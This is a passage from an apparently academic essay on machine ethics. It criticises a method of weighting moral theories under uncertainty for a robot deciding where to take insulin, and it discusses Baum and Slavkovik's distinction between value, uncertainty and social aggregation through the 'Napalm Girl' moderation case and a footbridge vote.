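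This defence is hard to accept. The robot's real worry is that the insulin may not be needed, which is uncertainty about a fact. It should therefore lower the value of saving the insulin on both theories, which might then no longer favour the left room. If it changes the theories' weights instead, it goes right even though both theories still favour going left.

The method also depends on where each theory's zero is set. Changing act utilitarianism's values for the left and right rooms from 1 and 0 to 11 and 10 would preserve its ranking and the gap between them. But the left room would then average 8.2 and the right room about 3.9, so the robot would go left. With fixed weights, adding the same amount to all of a theory's values would make no difference to the choice. If the weights represent people, the original result is stranger still, because the robot acts against the judgement of everyone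 it serves. The residents might agree to this if they learned how badly the robot predicts consequences, but then they would probably change their minds about the left room as well.

### What a vote leaves undecided

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of aggregation that a decision-maker may need. Value aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as privacy and historical importance. Uncertainty aggregation combines possible facts and moral theories, weighted by probability. Social aggregation combines the opinions of different people. They argue that designers can't use social aggregation to avoid the moral questions in the other two, because it only moves those questions elsewhere.

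One example is a website that has to decide whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, which counts in favour of removing it and against keeping it. It is also historically important, which counts in favour of keeping it and against removing it. Finally, it is in the public domain, which favours keeping it but is neutral about removing it. Removal therefore has one consideration for it and one against, while keeping the picture has two for it and one against. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, the site must keep the picture. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, the site may neither keep it nor remove it.

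The site could ask the public instead, but it would still have to decide who may vote, what to ask and how to count the answers. The woman in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive, and someone has to decide whether her opinion counts for more than a stranger's. Baum and Slavkovik also discuss Amartya Sen's idea that some matters should be left to individuals. If one person wants her own phone to block all nudity, a vote among millions of other users seems to have no authority over that choice.

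The same questions arise on the footbridge. If only the six people in danger vote, and each votes to save his own life, the five workmen outvote the large man. If anyone the officer would use or injure has a veto, the large man can stop her from pushing him and perhaps from taking his pack. If the whole town votes, the result depends on people who are in no danger. To choose between these rules, the officer has to decide whether other people may vote on the man's claim to his own body, and the utilitarians and deontologists already disagree about that.

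This is a strong argument against presenting a vote as morally neutral, but it doesn't show that voting is useless. Residents who will never agree about pushing the man might still agree on a procedure, as people with opposed politics often accept the same election rules. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they want designers to state its moral assumptions so that people can challenge them. A town can debate those assumptions before an emergency, while nobody knows who will be on the bridge. The large man would have much less reason to accept a rule that the officer chose after the trolley was on its way.
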